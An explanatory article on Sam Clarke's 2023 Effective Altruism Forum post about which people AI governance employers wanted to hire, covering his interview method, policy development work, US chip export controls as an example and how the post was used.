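# Sam Clarke's "Some talent needs in AI governance" (2023)

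## What is Sam Clarke's post, and how was it researched?

*Some talent needs in AI governance* (2023) is a short report by the researcher Sam Clarke on the kinds of people employers in AI governance wanted to hire. Clarke posted it on 13 June 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. He had interviewed a small number of people who were hiring at research organisations, policy think tanks and AI labs (the companies that build the most advanced AI systems). Every organisation he talked to wanted people for policy development, which means working out concrete proposals for what a government, AI lab or other key actor should do. He wrote for people choosing which skills to learn and for people who find and train newcomers.

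### The field and its vocabulary

AI governance is work on the rules, institutions and decisions that shape how people build and use advanced AI. It includes the work of a government official who drafts a licensing rule for AI developers, and of an AI lab employee who works out which tests a new model must pass before release. Definitions tend to be broad. For example, researcher Matthijs Maas's definition, which appears in *A summary of current work in AI governance*, includes norms, laws, politics and institutions, and covers research on AI systems as well as their use. Researchers in technical AI safety, a neighbouring field, try to make AI systems do what their designers intend.

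Clarke's part of the field grew out of longtermism, the view that an action's effects on the far future should count heavily, perhaps most heavily, in deciding whether to take it. Longtermists pay particular attention to AI because it could cause a disaster that kills everyone or permanently takes the future out of human hands. Such a disaster would mean losing all the generations that might have followed as well as the one alive at the time. Many people work on AI governance for other reasons, such as concerns about discrimination, privacy or jobs, and the same law can matter to both groups.

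Field-building is work that helps a field grow, such as finding, training and placing people. Much of it happens through fellowships, which are selective, fixed-term programmes where newcomers do supervised work, often as a route to a job. A field's talent pipeline is the set of courses, fellowships and first jobs through which people enter it. People who run parts of this pipeline have to guess what employers will want a year or two later, and in 2023 they had little written information on which to base those guesses.

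### The author and the two employers he named

Clarke had by then worked full-time in AI governance for about three years, including roughly six months on questions about the talent pipeline with the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in Oxford. An undated biography from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), *Sam Clarke*, lists his job as Strategy Manager at GovAI and his background as computer science and philosophy. He had previously studied the main sources of risk from advanced AI at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

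His forum posts, collected under *Sam Clarke*, go back to 2021 and include two surveys, one on how AI might cause an existential catastrophe and one on whose forecasts people rely on to estimate when advanced AI will arrive. The most useful post for newcomers is probably his January 2022 overview of longtermist AI governance. It arranged the work from foundational to applied, starting with research on which goals to pursue, then research on plans for reaching them, and finally developing policies, arguing for them and putting them into practice. Clarke guessed at the time that only around 60 people worked in AI governance out of concern for its very long-term effects. In a comment under the overview, he listed topics he had not had time to cover, including where the bottlenecks were and what kinds of people might suit each kind of work, both of which the 2023 post addresses.

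GovAI has pursued its mission since 2016 and left the University of Oxford in 2021 to become a separate organisation. According to its *Annual Report 2023* (2024), GovAI produces research and advice for governments and companies, and also trains people and helps them into jobs. Its three-month fellowships took 24 researchers in 2023, up from 12 in 2022. It spent $3.9 million in 2023 and had a team of 25 by May 2024. Its largest funder was Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that also funded other work on AI risk. Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI* (2023) records a $3 million grant from May 2023, a figure the funder updated in July 2024.

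Rethink Priorities, the other employer Clarke named, is a think tank that does research for funders and organisations across many causes. Its AI Governance & Strategy team had 11 staff in June 2023, as Aird, Acharya, Guest and colleagues (2023) wrote in *RP's AI Governance and Strategy team*. The team had recently narrowed its work to four areas, each with one to three people:

- compute governance, which means governing AI through the chips and data centres that train and run it;
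- lab governance, or the measures AI labs can take themselves;
- China, including its relations with the West over AI;
- US regulation.

Most of these workstreams had started only that spring, and much of their output went privately to decision-makers. One good hire or one failed search affects an organisation of this size more than it would a ministry.

### Why hiring had become urgent

Clarke attributed the high demand to windows of opportunity, because chances to get a useful policy adopted had begun to come up more often. Events in the six weeks before his post support this explanation. OpenAI had released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and by the following May heads of government were meeting the people who ran the leading labs. The White House's *Readout of White House Meeting with CEOs* (2023) describes a 4 May meeting where the president and vice-president called it imperative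 to reduce both current and potential risks. On 16 May a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rules for AI, transcribed in the US Senate's *Oversight of A.I.* (2023). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified there that government intervention would be critical, as O'Brien (2023) reported in *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems*.

At the end of May 2023, the risk of extinction from AI, until then mostly a concern of specialists, became a leading topic in the debate. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, together with the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked this risk with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) is dated 30 May. Eight days later, the UK government's *UK to host first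 global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) announced a summit on AI safety for that autumn. Britain had already set up an expert taskforce with £100 million in funding.

Governments were also working on AI policy. CSET (2023), a Georgetown University think tank on technology and security, reported in its 15 June newsletter that the European Parliament had voted 499 to 28 for its version of the EU's AI Act, a law that sorts AI systems by risk, the day after Clarke's post. The G7 countries had opened talks on AI governance at their Hiroshima summit. The White House's science office was collecting public comments on a national AI strategy until 7 July, which left think tanks a few weeks to write something specific.

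The shift was already changing the work of the organisations that were hiring. Aird and colleagues wrote that public and government concern had grown more than expected, and that their team should move somewhat towards governments, faster projects and work directly relevant to decisions. Events were moving faster, strategic research was becoming somewhat outdated sooner, and decision-makers wanted more from the team than its staff could supply. Looking back on the year, GovAI wrote that governments and companies felt pressure to act but were unsure what to do and had few concrete proposals to choose from. It was also seeing more job openings in AI governance than ever before.

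These two accounts agree with Clarke's, but they come from the two employers he named, both of which depended on donors who had to believe in the need. The UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), a progress report from September, offers a more independent sign that expertise was scarce. When the taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, arrived in June, the responsible department had about 1,500 civil servants and only one researcher on frontier AI, who had paused a PhD to join. Hogarth was recruiting when he wrote this, so he had a reason to make the starting point look bare. He was also counting machine-learning researchers, so his figure is better evidence of the department's lack of technical knowledge than of a shortage of people who could write policy.

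### About five hours of conversation

Clarke's interviews were semi-structured, meaning the interviewer brings a set of topics but follows up freely on what each person says. The format suits questions like "what is missing in the people who apply?", where the range of answers isn't yet known. However, it makes it hard to count how many people hold a given view, because two interviewees may never have faced the same question. Clarke also talked with two people about technical work for AI governance, such as testing models for dangerous abilities. He says they had relevant expertise but does not say that they were hiring. His remarks on which technical researchers the field lacked appear to rest on those two conversations.

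Clarke doesn't say in the post how many people he interviewed. A reader asked on 29 June 2023, and a copy of the thread from August 2026 shows no answer. In a same-day companion post, he estimates that he spent about five hours talking with people who were hiring. He names two research organisations and refers to think tanks and labs in the plural, so with one interviewee per employer there would have been at least six. Five hours would allow six conversations averaging fifty minutes, or ten averaging thirty. Six to ten interviews seems likely, though nothing in the post confirms it.

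Unanimity among so few employers is weaker evidence than it sounds. If only 61% of employers in the field wanted policy developers, six picked at random would still all want them about one time in twenty (0.61^6 ≈ 0.05). For ten employers, the equivalent figure is 74%. Clarke probably did not pick at random, either. He does not explain how he chose his interviewees, but someone who worked with GovAI would most easily have reached employers who shared much of its outlook. Ben Garfinkel, GovAI's director, gave him feedback and research guidance on the project. That closeness probably helped people speak frankly, but it also means that nobody at a distance from GovAI chose the questions.

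The AI governance field was tiny, though. If about 60 people made up its longtermist core at the start of 2022, half a dozen well-chosen interviews in mid-2023 could cover a fair share of the teams that hired such people, even allowing for growth in between. The interviews are decent evidence of what the employers Clarke reached wanted and why, but they cannot establish how many vacancies existed or how the needs ranked across the field.

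The interviews are also weak evidence about the supply of candidates. Clarke wrote that few people could do policy development, because it requires both broad strategic judgement and detailed knowledge of how an institution works. He may well have been right, but he heard this from employers, and he reports no conversations with applicants or application numbers. Employers see only the people who apply and how they do in the selection process, so they would have seen the same shortage if capable people had never heard of the job or had been rejected for poor reasons.

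Clarke names only GovAI and Rethink Priorities, and readers can check his account of both. He lists four areas in which Rethink Priorities hoped to hire, the same four that Aird and colleagues describe. GovAI said it was creating a new policy team because the field needed more rigorous work on what governments and AI labs should do in the next few years, which fits what Clarke reports of its hiring. He refers only to "some" teams at think tanks and labs, so readers can't check what he says about them.

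Clarke used "interested in hiring" to describe the broad kind of person an employer would probably look for when it next opened a hiring round. He warned that the employer would not necessarily advertise that exact role soon. Rethink Priorities' vacancy in compute governance, for example, closed on 12 June, according to a notice accompanying the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Aird on Strategies for Reducing AI Existential Risk* (2023). Clarke's post came out the next day, too late for its readers to apply. The Rethink Priorities team hoped to begin hiring for several workstreams in September or October, if it could raise the money.

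Clarke notes in a footnote that the interviews informed the lists of useful skills, but the employers did not necessarily endorse them. Many of the entries also appear, almost word for word, in the companion post, which sets out Clarke's own framework for the field and draws on many more hours of conversation with researchers about their work. A reader therefore cannot tell which skills an employer asked for and which Clarke added because he thought them important. He describes his remarks on where junior researchers fall short as anecdotal and says they will apply only to some people.

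The interviews provide detail that job adverts leave out. An advert lists the requirements for one post and seldom explains them. Clarke could ask why an employer wanted a skill, which of the usual qualifications it discounted, and what was holding the team back. He learned, for example, that the lack of a research manager had limited Rethink Priorities' growth until it recently hired one. Other people told him that knowing who is working on what in AI governance matters little in many hiring processes, because newcomers learn it quickly. He could also record a need before anyone had the budget or the job description for it. This is more useful than a list of the month's vacancies to a student who will need a year or two to learn how a government department makes decisions.

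## Which people were employers looking for, and what does each job involve?

Policy developers were the only kind of worker that all of Clarke's interviewees wanted. A policy developer takes a widely shared aim, such as better coordination between the leading AI labs, and develops it into a proposal that a particular government or lab could adopt. One of Clarke's examples is a licensing scheme that would require labs to get a third party's approval before training certain kinds of AI system.

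An organisation with no proposal ready would miss the new windows of opportunity, but Clarke thought that few people had both of the abilities needed to do the job, which are judging whether a policy would do good overall and knowing an institution well enough to say what its staff would have to do to carry the policy out. People probably tend to learn the first in research and the second through years in a ministry or a company.

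### Judging whether a policy would help

Clarke illustrates the first ability with a question: would AI risk fall if the US government used antitrust law to stop big technology companies from buying AI start-ups? An analyst has to list the ways in which such a ban could matter, break them into smaller questions and estimate how much each one counts. The considerations Clarke gives form a tree:

- Would the ban speed up or slow down AI progress, and by how much?
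  - How does the pace of progress affect the level of risk?
  - How does the structure of the market affect the pace?
    - How much progress comes from more computing power, and how much from new ideas?
    - Would researchers have new ideas faster if they worked at a larger number of start-ups?
- Would the ban strengthen or weaken the West's position in AI relative to China?
- Would it make safety rules easier or harder for the US government to enact?
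- Would it change the odds that a given company, such as Alphabet, plays a leading role in developing the most powerful systems?

If progress depends mainly on computing power, the ban might slow it by keeping start-ups apart from the companies that own the most chips. If new ideas matter more, having more independent start-ups might speed it up.

Uncertainty also builds up along a branch. Suppose an analyst is 60% sure that the ban would slow progress and, independently, 70% sure that slower progress is safer. Along this branch, the ban reduces risk if both judgements are right or both are wrong, so the probability that it reduces risk is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54, even though the analyst is fairly confident in each judgement. An analyst who notices this early can move to a branch where a week's work would settle more. Clarke thought this sense of what to investigate and what to assume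 was very valuable, because anyone who tries to research the whole tree gets bogged down.

He also wanted policy developers to choose the right level of detail. Sometimes it makes sense to ask whether agreements to limit the spread of AI are a good idea in general, and sometimes whether particular labs should adopt a particular test.

### Turning the judgement into a plan

For the second half of the work, Clarke gives a template for a plan. The plan should cover which office ought to act, its legal authority, the regulation, the technical details, what could go wrong and how to limit the damage. The US export controls on AI chips, which the Commerce Department introduced in October 2022, show how much knowledge such a plan requires.

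| Blank in the template | The chip controls of October 2022 |
|---|---|
| Office | The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department |
| Legal authority | The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 |
| Regulation | Exporters need a licence to send certain advanced chips, or computers containing them, to China, and officials start from a presumption of refusal |
| Technical details | The requirement covers chips that reach both a data-transfer threshold and a performance threshold |
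| What could go wrong | Designers make chips that stay just below a threshold, buyers go through other countries, and firms misread the rule |
| Remedies | Put the rule into force as an interim one, collect comments and revise it |

The entry on what could go wrong draws on later events. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence for chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and scored at least 4,800 for performance. The score is the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second scores 4,800.

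A chip needed a licence only if it reached both thresholds, so a designer could avoid the licence by staying below one of them. On 7 November 2022, a month after the bureau released the rule, Nvidia confirmed that it was offering Chinese customers a new chip, the A800. Lee (2022), in *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls*, reported that the A800 exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 600 for the A100, which it could replace. An industry analyst told Lee that the A800 looked like a repackaged A100 but would perform clearly worse in a data centre where thousands of chips work together.

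The bureau revised the rule in October 2023. According to CSET, officials believed that chips like the A800 could train AI models almost as well as the restricted ones, so they dropped the data-transfer test. A data-centre chip now needed a full licence if it scored 4,800 or more, or if it scored at least 1,600 and had a performance density (its score divided by its area in square millimetres) of at least 5.92. The second test was aimed at buyers who might otherwise replace one chip scoring 4,800 with three scoring 1,600. A designer could still avoid the full licence by spreading a score of 1,600 over more than about 270 square millimetres, but the chip would be less efficient. Officials expected the new rule to cover the A800 and its successor, the H800, Export Compliance Daily reported.

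The revision also extended the controls to 43 more countries and to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. It did not stop Chinese companies from renting the same chips through cloud providers, a gap that CSET expected officials to address within a year.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) responds to many of the 43 public comments on the 2022 rule. One commenter thought that only a small group of people with expertise in both export law and semiconductors could fully understand the rule, and that other firms would break it unknowingly or give up lawful trade to be safe. The bureau disagreed but simplified the calculation. Other commenters wanted more notice, and the bureau answered that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile parts.

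Clarke wanted policy developers to foresee practical problems. A reader who had judged an AI policy contest commented under his post that entrants' main failing was to overlook the people a rule would affect. Entrants had not asked whether those people could understand the rule, comply with it and prove that they had complied.

### Where the chip rules stand now

Officials have repeatedly changed the controls. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, but in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then loosened the rules for China. Since January 2026 officials have considered exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips case by case. A chip's performance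 score must be below 21,000, more than four times the 2022 threshold. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of those to US customers, and an independent US laboratory must test the chips first.

Sales under this policy have stopped, at least for now. Nvidia said on 17 November 2026 that it had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China after selling $2.4 billion worth (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). It also left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its quarterly forecast (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026).

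Two days after Nvidia's announcement, a new rule took effect that narrows the rental gap. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is a combined score of 12 million, which is equivalent to 2,500 chips scoring 4,800 each. The rule also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

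Clarke wanted policy developers to know how an institution works in practice as well as on paper. This rule is a good example of the difference. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued it, but according to the announcement in the bureau's *News and Updates*, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. A researcher who took a proposal only to the bureau might never have reached the people drafting the text.

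### Research at GovAI and Rethink Priorities

GovAI wanted researchers who could develop their own agenda and carry it out largely independently. In mid-2023 it was especially interested in agendas that fed into policy development. It also valued people who could write "touchstone" pieces, which explain, clarify and justify an important idea so that others can build on it. Writing one doesn't require new ideas, since most of the work is finding out what makes an existing idea hard to follow and how best to present it.

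Rethink Priorities also wanted researchers with their own research agendas, for its four areas of compute governance, lab governance, China and US regulation. Policy development would be only part of their work. Each area requires different background knowledge. A compute researcher should be able to follow the density calculation above, while someone working on China needs to know about its AI companies and its relations with the West. Clarke thought it was often more valuable to know a lot about one or two important subjects with few other experts than a little about many, and gave AI hardware, information security and the Chinese AI industry as examples.

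Clarke thought researchers did not need a science degree, but they had to be comfortable with probability, statistics and expected value (the average of possible outcomes, weighted by their likelihood). They also had to learn new subjects quickly and write well. Much of his list concerns honest reasoning. He wanted people who examine the best arguments on both sides and show readers how they reached their conclusions. He warned against relying too heavily on one kind of evidence, such as expert opinion or a single game-theory model.

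### Work with governments and inside AI labs

Think tanks wanted policy developers who would work faster and closer to government. These developers would choose an action for a government to take, write the plan and start getting it carried out. Clarke thought academics and independent researchers were better placed to work on foundational questions. People near government have the advantage when an official suddenly needs a decision memo, a short paper that helps someone choose between options.

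The November 2026 chip rule shows how quickly this work moves. The bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster identifies the 12 million threshold as a key point for companies to address. A think tank that prefers a different threshold has about sixty days to work it out and defend it. Nobody could learn the whole subject in that time, so Clarke looked for people with enough scientific background to learn the details of semiconductors and chip factories quickly. They also had to be willing to make decisions before they had all the facts, revise their plans when the politics changed, and learn from wrong decisions without dwelling on them.

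AI labs also wanted policy developers to work out what the lab itself should do. Some wanted people for stakeholder management too, which means winning and keeping the support of the people a policy depends on. Suppose a lab's governance team proposes that no new model go on sale until it passes a test for dangerous abilities. Engineers would have to give up computing time to run the test, product managers to accept possible launch delays, and executives to agree in advance on who could stop a launch. Someone has to explain the plan to all of them, find out what each will accept, and go back to them when the plan changes.

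The skills Clarke lists for this work are mostly social. They include emotional intelligence, clear speech, professionalism and a good understanding of how the lab makes decisions. In his companion post, he also noted that a PhD brings more formal seniority at some labs, and that a master's degree makes it easier to get hired at some think tanks. Think tanks also had some demand for people who could build agreement around a policy.

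Clarke's report on the interviews doesn't list public communications as a separate role, although his companion post treats it as a distinct kind of work. In a comment on the report, a reader who worked in corporate communications asked whether any interviewee had mentioned it.

### Technical work and poorly scoped questions

From his two conversations about technical work, Clarke drew up a list of useful tasks:

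- designing tests that show whether an AI model poses extreme risks;
- improving information security at the companies trying to build human-level AI, and at their suppliers;
- forecasting the development of advanced AI;
- investigating hardware, for example whether tamper-proof monitoring of training runs is feasible.

Organisations can contract out some of this work. For example, a security engineer can protect a supplier's servers without knowing much about AI governance. Poorly scoped questions are harder to contract out, because someone must clarify or change them before anyone can answer them. Clarke's example is "how good will decentralised AI training get?" Decentralised training spreads a single training run over many smaller computing clusters instead of the usual large one.

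A contractor would first have to ask what "good" means. It could refer to cost, speed or the size of the largest model that anyone could train this way, and each would make a different project. The right choice depends on who wants to know and why. A regulator who plans to monitor large data centres needs to know whether a developer could escape notice by using many small ones. The contractor would then have to study how much slower and more expensive training gets when every site stays below the size that the regulator monitors. Early results may change the question again. If training gets only slightly slower and more expensive, the regulator has to ask what else to monitor, and a client can't write that into a contract in advance.

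Similar questions have come up in the chip controls. The 2022 data-transfer test made sense only if slower links between chips would hold back training, and the bureau dropped it a year later. The 2026 rule adds together the computing power of "linked data centers", meaning sites that share work over a network. A good answer to Clarke's question would help officials judge which sites to count as linked.

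Clarke reported a particular shortage of technical researchers who could handle such questions. They need both technical expertise and an aptitude for macrostrategy, which is research on broad questions with no settled method, where researchers also have to decide what to ask.

### Two other lists from 2023

Akash, another forum contributor, listed talent gaps in 2023 after one-to-one conversations with several AI governance professionals. The list covers model evaluations, compute governance, security, labs' policies on publishing research and sharing models, and communication about AI risk. Akash warned that the method was not rigorous and that the list probably gave too much weight to topics Akash already valued.

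The grantmaker Open Philanthropy published its own list in December 2023. *AI Governance Talent Profiles We'd Like to See* (Hazell, 2023) describes twelve kinds of people who might apply to Open Philanthropy's career development programme, which funds things such as graduate study, unpaid internships and periods of career change. Hazell, too, had talked with AI governance experts about talent needs. Open Philanthropy has since become Coefficient Giving, which says the programme was still taking applications in May 2026.

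| Kind of person | Clarke | Akash | Hazell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy specialists | Policy developers, for every employer | People who can design agreements between labs and standards for monitoring compute | Washington policy professionals, lawyers, and experts on treaties and technical standards |
| Hardware experts | Researchers on chips and the monitoring of training runs | People with technical backgrounds, ideally in hardware | Engineers from chip and cloud companies |
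| Security experts | People to protect labs and their suppliers | Security professionals, and generalists willing to learn | Specialists with experience at a major technology company |
| Model testers | People to develop tests for extreme risks | Engineers, and people who understand how AI systems might go wrong | Machine-learning researchers who want to change direction |
| Public communicators | In his companion post only | Writers, podcasters and people who can explain technical ideas to policymakers | Writers suited to journalism |

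All three writers wanted hardware, security and testing expertise. Akash and Hazell list public communicators. Clarke includes public communication in his companion post but not among the needs he reports from his interviews. Hazell also wanted an economist who studies growth and a biologist who knows biosecurity policy.

Hazell also describes more experienced people than Clarke does. His profiles include someone with ten or more years of professional work, someone with years in Washington and a record of changing policy, and an academic who could found a research institution. Clarke describes skills and calls experience in or near the relevant institution very helpful but not strictly necessary, which leaves more room for people early in their careers. The lists differ partly because Hazell's describes people a funder hoped to attract, many of whom would be changing careers, and gives little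 information about which posts were open.

Where the three lists agree, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three independent surveys, because all three writers relied on conversations with people in the same small field, and Hazell was writing for GovAI's largest funder.

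## What did the post advise, how was it used, and what did it leave out?

Clarke asked employers where junior researchers tended to fall short and ended his post with their answers. Most of his practical advice is in that last section, which can help newcomers decide what to study after reading the list of shortages.

### Advice to junior researchers

Clarke thought people underrated plain factual knowledge, especially for policy development. He wanted more researchers who were willing to leave what he called "Abstraction Land" and learn details in areas such as these:

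- how policymaking works in a particular jurisdiction, including who holds which powers and how officials actually reach decisions;
- how developers train the most advanced AI systems;
- past cases, such as how the US regulated cybersecurity;
- competition, privacy, product safety and intellectual property law.

Abstract reasoning saves effort and lets a researcher think about many similar cases at once, but Clarke warned that people underestimate how much predictive power they lose by leaving out details. For example, he asked about stopping big technology companies from buying AI start-ups. An analyst could spend a week on how such a ban would affect the pace of progress without knowing that a large company can instead hire most of a start-up's staff and license its technology. That fact might change the answer more than another week on the tree of considerations would.

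Clarke thought people overrated another kind of factual knowledge, which is who is doing what in AI governance and why. He compared it to "inside baseball", the details that only insiders follow. It's useful, but new employees soon pick it up, so a student is probably better off learning how a bill becomes law than learning the names of the teams at GovAI.

This advice suits researchers better than people who want to run fellowships or advise donors. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published material on hiring needs, argues that even a junior field-builder needs a wide network and a detailed picture of the field, and can't get them from reading groups. Clarke was reporting on employers who mostly wanted researchers and policy developers.

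Clarke advised people to practise writing because weak writing seemed to be holding some junior researchers back, and he thought most people could become good writers more easily than good reasoners. A month of writing practice may help those researchers more than a month spent on anything else on the list.

Breaking down complex questions is harder to practise. The post contains no exercises for it, but Clarke described several ways of training judgement in one of six short notes on field-building strategy that he posted separately on the forum:

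- Imagine being the grantmaker who must decide whether a project goes ahead, and ask "should this actually happen?" instead of looking for mistakes.
- Find a proposal on which people with good judgement have commented, hide their comments, write an assessment and compare.
- Investigate a question that a funder has already written up, then compare the two reports.
- Make forecasts. Clarke got some value from a beginners' tournament on Metaculus, a forecasting site.

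He suggested doing these with a friend and a time limit. He had tried or considered trying them, but he didn't report how much they helped. Forecasting has the advantage that learners can eventually check their predictions against what happened. With the other exercises, they can only check whether an experienced person agrees, and that person may be wrong too.

Clarke's last piece of advice applies to some jobs inside companies and political institutions that require candidates to come across as mature and professional. He doesn't suggest that everyone should work on coming across this way.

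### Seven kinds of work, not eight

Clarke wrote his companion post, *Aptitudes for AI governance work*, partly for people trying to work out which jobs might suit them. He announces eight aptitudes but describes seven. The eight is probably a slip, since he also refers to the first four as research and the "latter three" as more practical.

| Aptitude | The work | Skills or examples Clarke gives |
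|---|---|---|
| Macrostrategy | Investigating broad questions with no settled method | Thinking of many considerations and weighing them |
| Policy development | Turning an aim into a concrete proposal | Knowing how a particular institution works |
| Well-scoped research | Answering a question that is already clear | Deep knowledge of one or two subjects |
| Distillation | Clarifying existing ideas and presenting them well | Writing, and knowing which details to leave out |
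| Public communication | Explaining AI issues to researchers, policymakers or the public | Books, podcasts, open letters |
| Political and bureaucratic work | Rising to an influential position in or near a government or lab | Social skills, professionalism, project management |
| Management and mentorship | Directing people and helping them improve | Coaching, hiring, and being good at the work itself |

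Sorting the field by type of work helps readers who would otherwise choose between employers. The same think tank may need one person to decide which questions matter and another to answer them, and few people enjoy both. Someone who likes digging into a clear question but hates having to come up with one can aim for well-scoped research. Policy development may also suit that person if someone else has already set the objective, because Clarke thought the work then required less macrostrategy.

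Clarke was more confident about the four research aptitudes than the other three, because most of his own work had been foundational research. He left out grantmaking and field-building. He also noted that many people doing valuable work were strong in several areas, so readers needn't pick just one.

The companion post describes the work better than it helps readers find out whether they can do it. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, suggested some tests in its 2023 review of AI governance careers, such as writing a response to existing work on AI policy and asking people in the field for feedback. It advised against spending much more than a month on independent research of this kind without meaningful funding or real encouragement. Someone who works better in a team may do badly at this test and still be good at the job.

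### Who used the post

The forum's staff curated the post in late June 2023, picking it out for readers' attention. JP Addison commented at the time that it was "gold dust" for people assessing their fit for the field, and singled out the passage on weighing different types of evidence. An archive page for Clarke shows 133 points and ten comments for the post, compared with 68 points and no comments for its companion, the framework. Either readers liked the report on employers more, or more of them saw it.

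The post's clearest use was in teaching. BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that runs courses on AI risk, republished the post on its site. The reading list *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)* includes it among six readings for the week on careers. TYPE III AUDIO published a narration of it as part of the readings for BlueDot's AI Safety Fundamentals governance course. According to AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Governance Course*, participants spent about five hours a week on the course, which had eight weeks of reading and discussion followed by a four-week project. BlueDot had designed the curriculum with experts at Cambridge and GovAI, so the course and the post came from the same small community.

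Other career advisers made less use of it. In its 2023 review, 80,000 Hours recommended Clarke's 2022 overview of the field but not this post. It doesn't mention the post in its more recent guides either. These include *AI policy and strategy research*, which covers many of the same skills, and *Want to upskill in AI policy* (2026), a list of 57 resources. Neither omission is a criticism, since 80,000 Hours describes the list as incomplete and a three-year-old account of hiring needs would be an odd recommendation for a beginner. Hazell doesn't mention Clarke in his talent profiles for Open Philanthropy, which he wrote on the same subject six months after the post.

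The 2026 reviewer borrows Clarke's definition of the skill of weighing considerations and relies on his account of what governance employers wanted, calling it "by far the most comprehensive public post about the topic". The reviewer also warns that the situation may have changed a lot in three years, so the praise partly reflects how little anyone else had published.

These uses show that people read the post and taught from it, but not that anyone got a job because of it or that an employer or fellowship changed its plans. The comments come closest to such evidence. Jamie Bernardi wrote in September 2023 that he came back to the post from time to time, and Matt Boulton, who worked in corporate communications and wanted to move into AI governance, found its emphasis on writing and stakeholder management encouraging.

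### What readers asked

Several readers asked about topics that Clarke's interviews hadn't covered. His only reply in the thread was to thank Addison, so the questions below are answered only where his published work covers them.

Bernardi asked whether Clarke had considered the needs of the civil service and the US Congress. Clarke reports no interviews with either, but he describes think-tank staff who develop plans for governments. His companion post also lists working inside a government under political and bureaucratic aptitudes. Readers can learn from the posts which skills government work takes, but not whether any government was hiring. Britain's new AI taskforce was recruiting that year.

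Another commenter, Angélina, objected more strongly that people in AI safety underestimated direct work in official institutions such as governments and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. She argued that small teams there could have considerable influence over a new area of policy, perhaps more than researchers could, especially if advanced AI arrived soon. Clarke would probably have partly agreed, because he wanted think-tank staff to start getting their plans carried out, but his report focused on the shortage of people who could write good proposals. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* is closer to Angélina's view and describes implementation as often a bigger bottleneck than good ideas.

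The same guide covers much of what Bernardi asked about. It advises most people against taking a junior civil service job as a first step towards influencing AI policy, because promotion is slow. In Congress, a common route is to join a member's personal staff and later move to a committee, where staff do more of the drafting. Nearly all congressional jobs are partisan, so early work for one party can rule out jobs with the other.

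A reader, weeatquince, asked which countries the talent needs applied to, pointing out that someone highly qualified for policy work in Britain might be badly underqualified in the US, India or Finland. Clarke's advice partly answers this by implying that writing, statistics and the ability to break down a question should be useful anywhere, while knowledge of a country's law and institutions is mostly useful only there. He doesn't say where the demand was, apart from mentioning Rethink Priorities' interest in China and US regulation.

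Moving to another country also involves obstacles that studying can't remove. Most US federal jobs require citizenship, as 80,000 Hours notes, and some require a security clearance that can take many months to get. The 2026 reviewer adds that people working on US policy will probably have to spend much of their time in Washington, and people working on EU policy will probably have to live in Brussels. Boulton asked whether the employers Clarke interviewed allowed remote work, but Clarke doesn't say.

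In February 2024 a commenter using the name AI Law argued that policy researchers often lacked experience outside research. The commenter said that people who go straight from a degree to a PhD and an academic post may not realise how cumbersome even a small policy change can be for those who carry it out. One of the best policy researchers the commenter knew had learned how people and logistics interact in a large organisation by working in a warehouse. Clarke had called experience in or near the relevant institution very helpful, but that would not include warehouse work. One example is weak evidence, but the argument fits Clarke's wish for policy developers who can foresee practical problems.

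Boulton's other question was whether any interviewee had mentioned communicators. Of Boulton's questions, Clarke answers this one best in his later writing. He says in his notes that more people with strong public communication skills would probably have been useful in the first half of 2023.

### Why current vacancies may mislead

Public communication was Clarke's example of a "position with a deadline", an important role that opens only briefly, so people must already have the skills when it does. Someone who began learning to explain AI risk when the heads of the labs signed their statement on extinction could not have been ready for that week's interviews. Employers' vacancies are a poor guide to such roles because the demand becomes visible only when it's too late to train for them.

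This was part of a broader doubt about the kind of research he had just published. In the note on what he considered the main uncertainties in field-building, Clarke asks which important kinds of people nobody was yet trying to hire. Some jobs are never advertised, and he gives the example of leading a policy team that would not exist unless its future leader had proposed it. People who want to get hired have a reason to train for advertised jobs, and employers have a reason to improve their own recruitment, but neither incentive helps much with jobs that don't exist yet.

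Clarke also expected that as AI became more important, more people would want to work on it, and they would bring different skills from the people already there. If the field is short of lawyers, for example, field-builders may not need to find and train some by the end of the year, because lawyers may arrive by themselves once there are important legal questions to answer. The field might do better to spend its effort on strategic thinking, where its existing members could have an advantage. Clarke was very uncertain about this argument. One weakness is that the first laws may be written, and the first court cases decided, before the lawyers arrive.

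Clarke also guessed that as very powerful AI approached, the work would involve less field-building and more public communication, policy development and founding of institutions.

He then countered that the argument for ignoring current vacancies is strongest if people already train efficiently for the jobs they can see. If they don't, helping them train can still do a lot of good.

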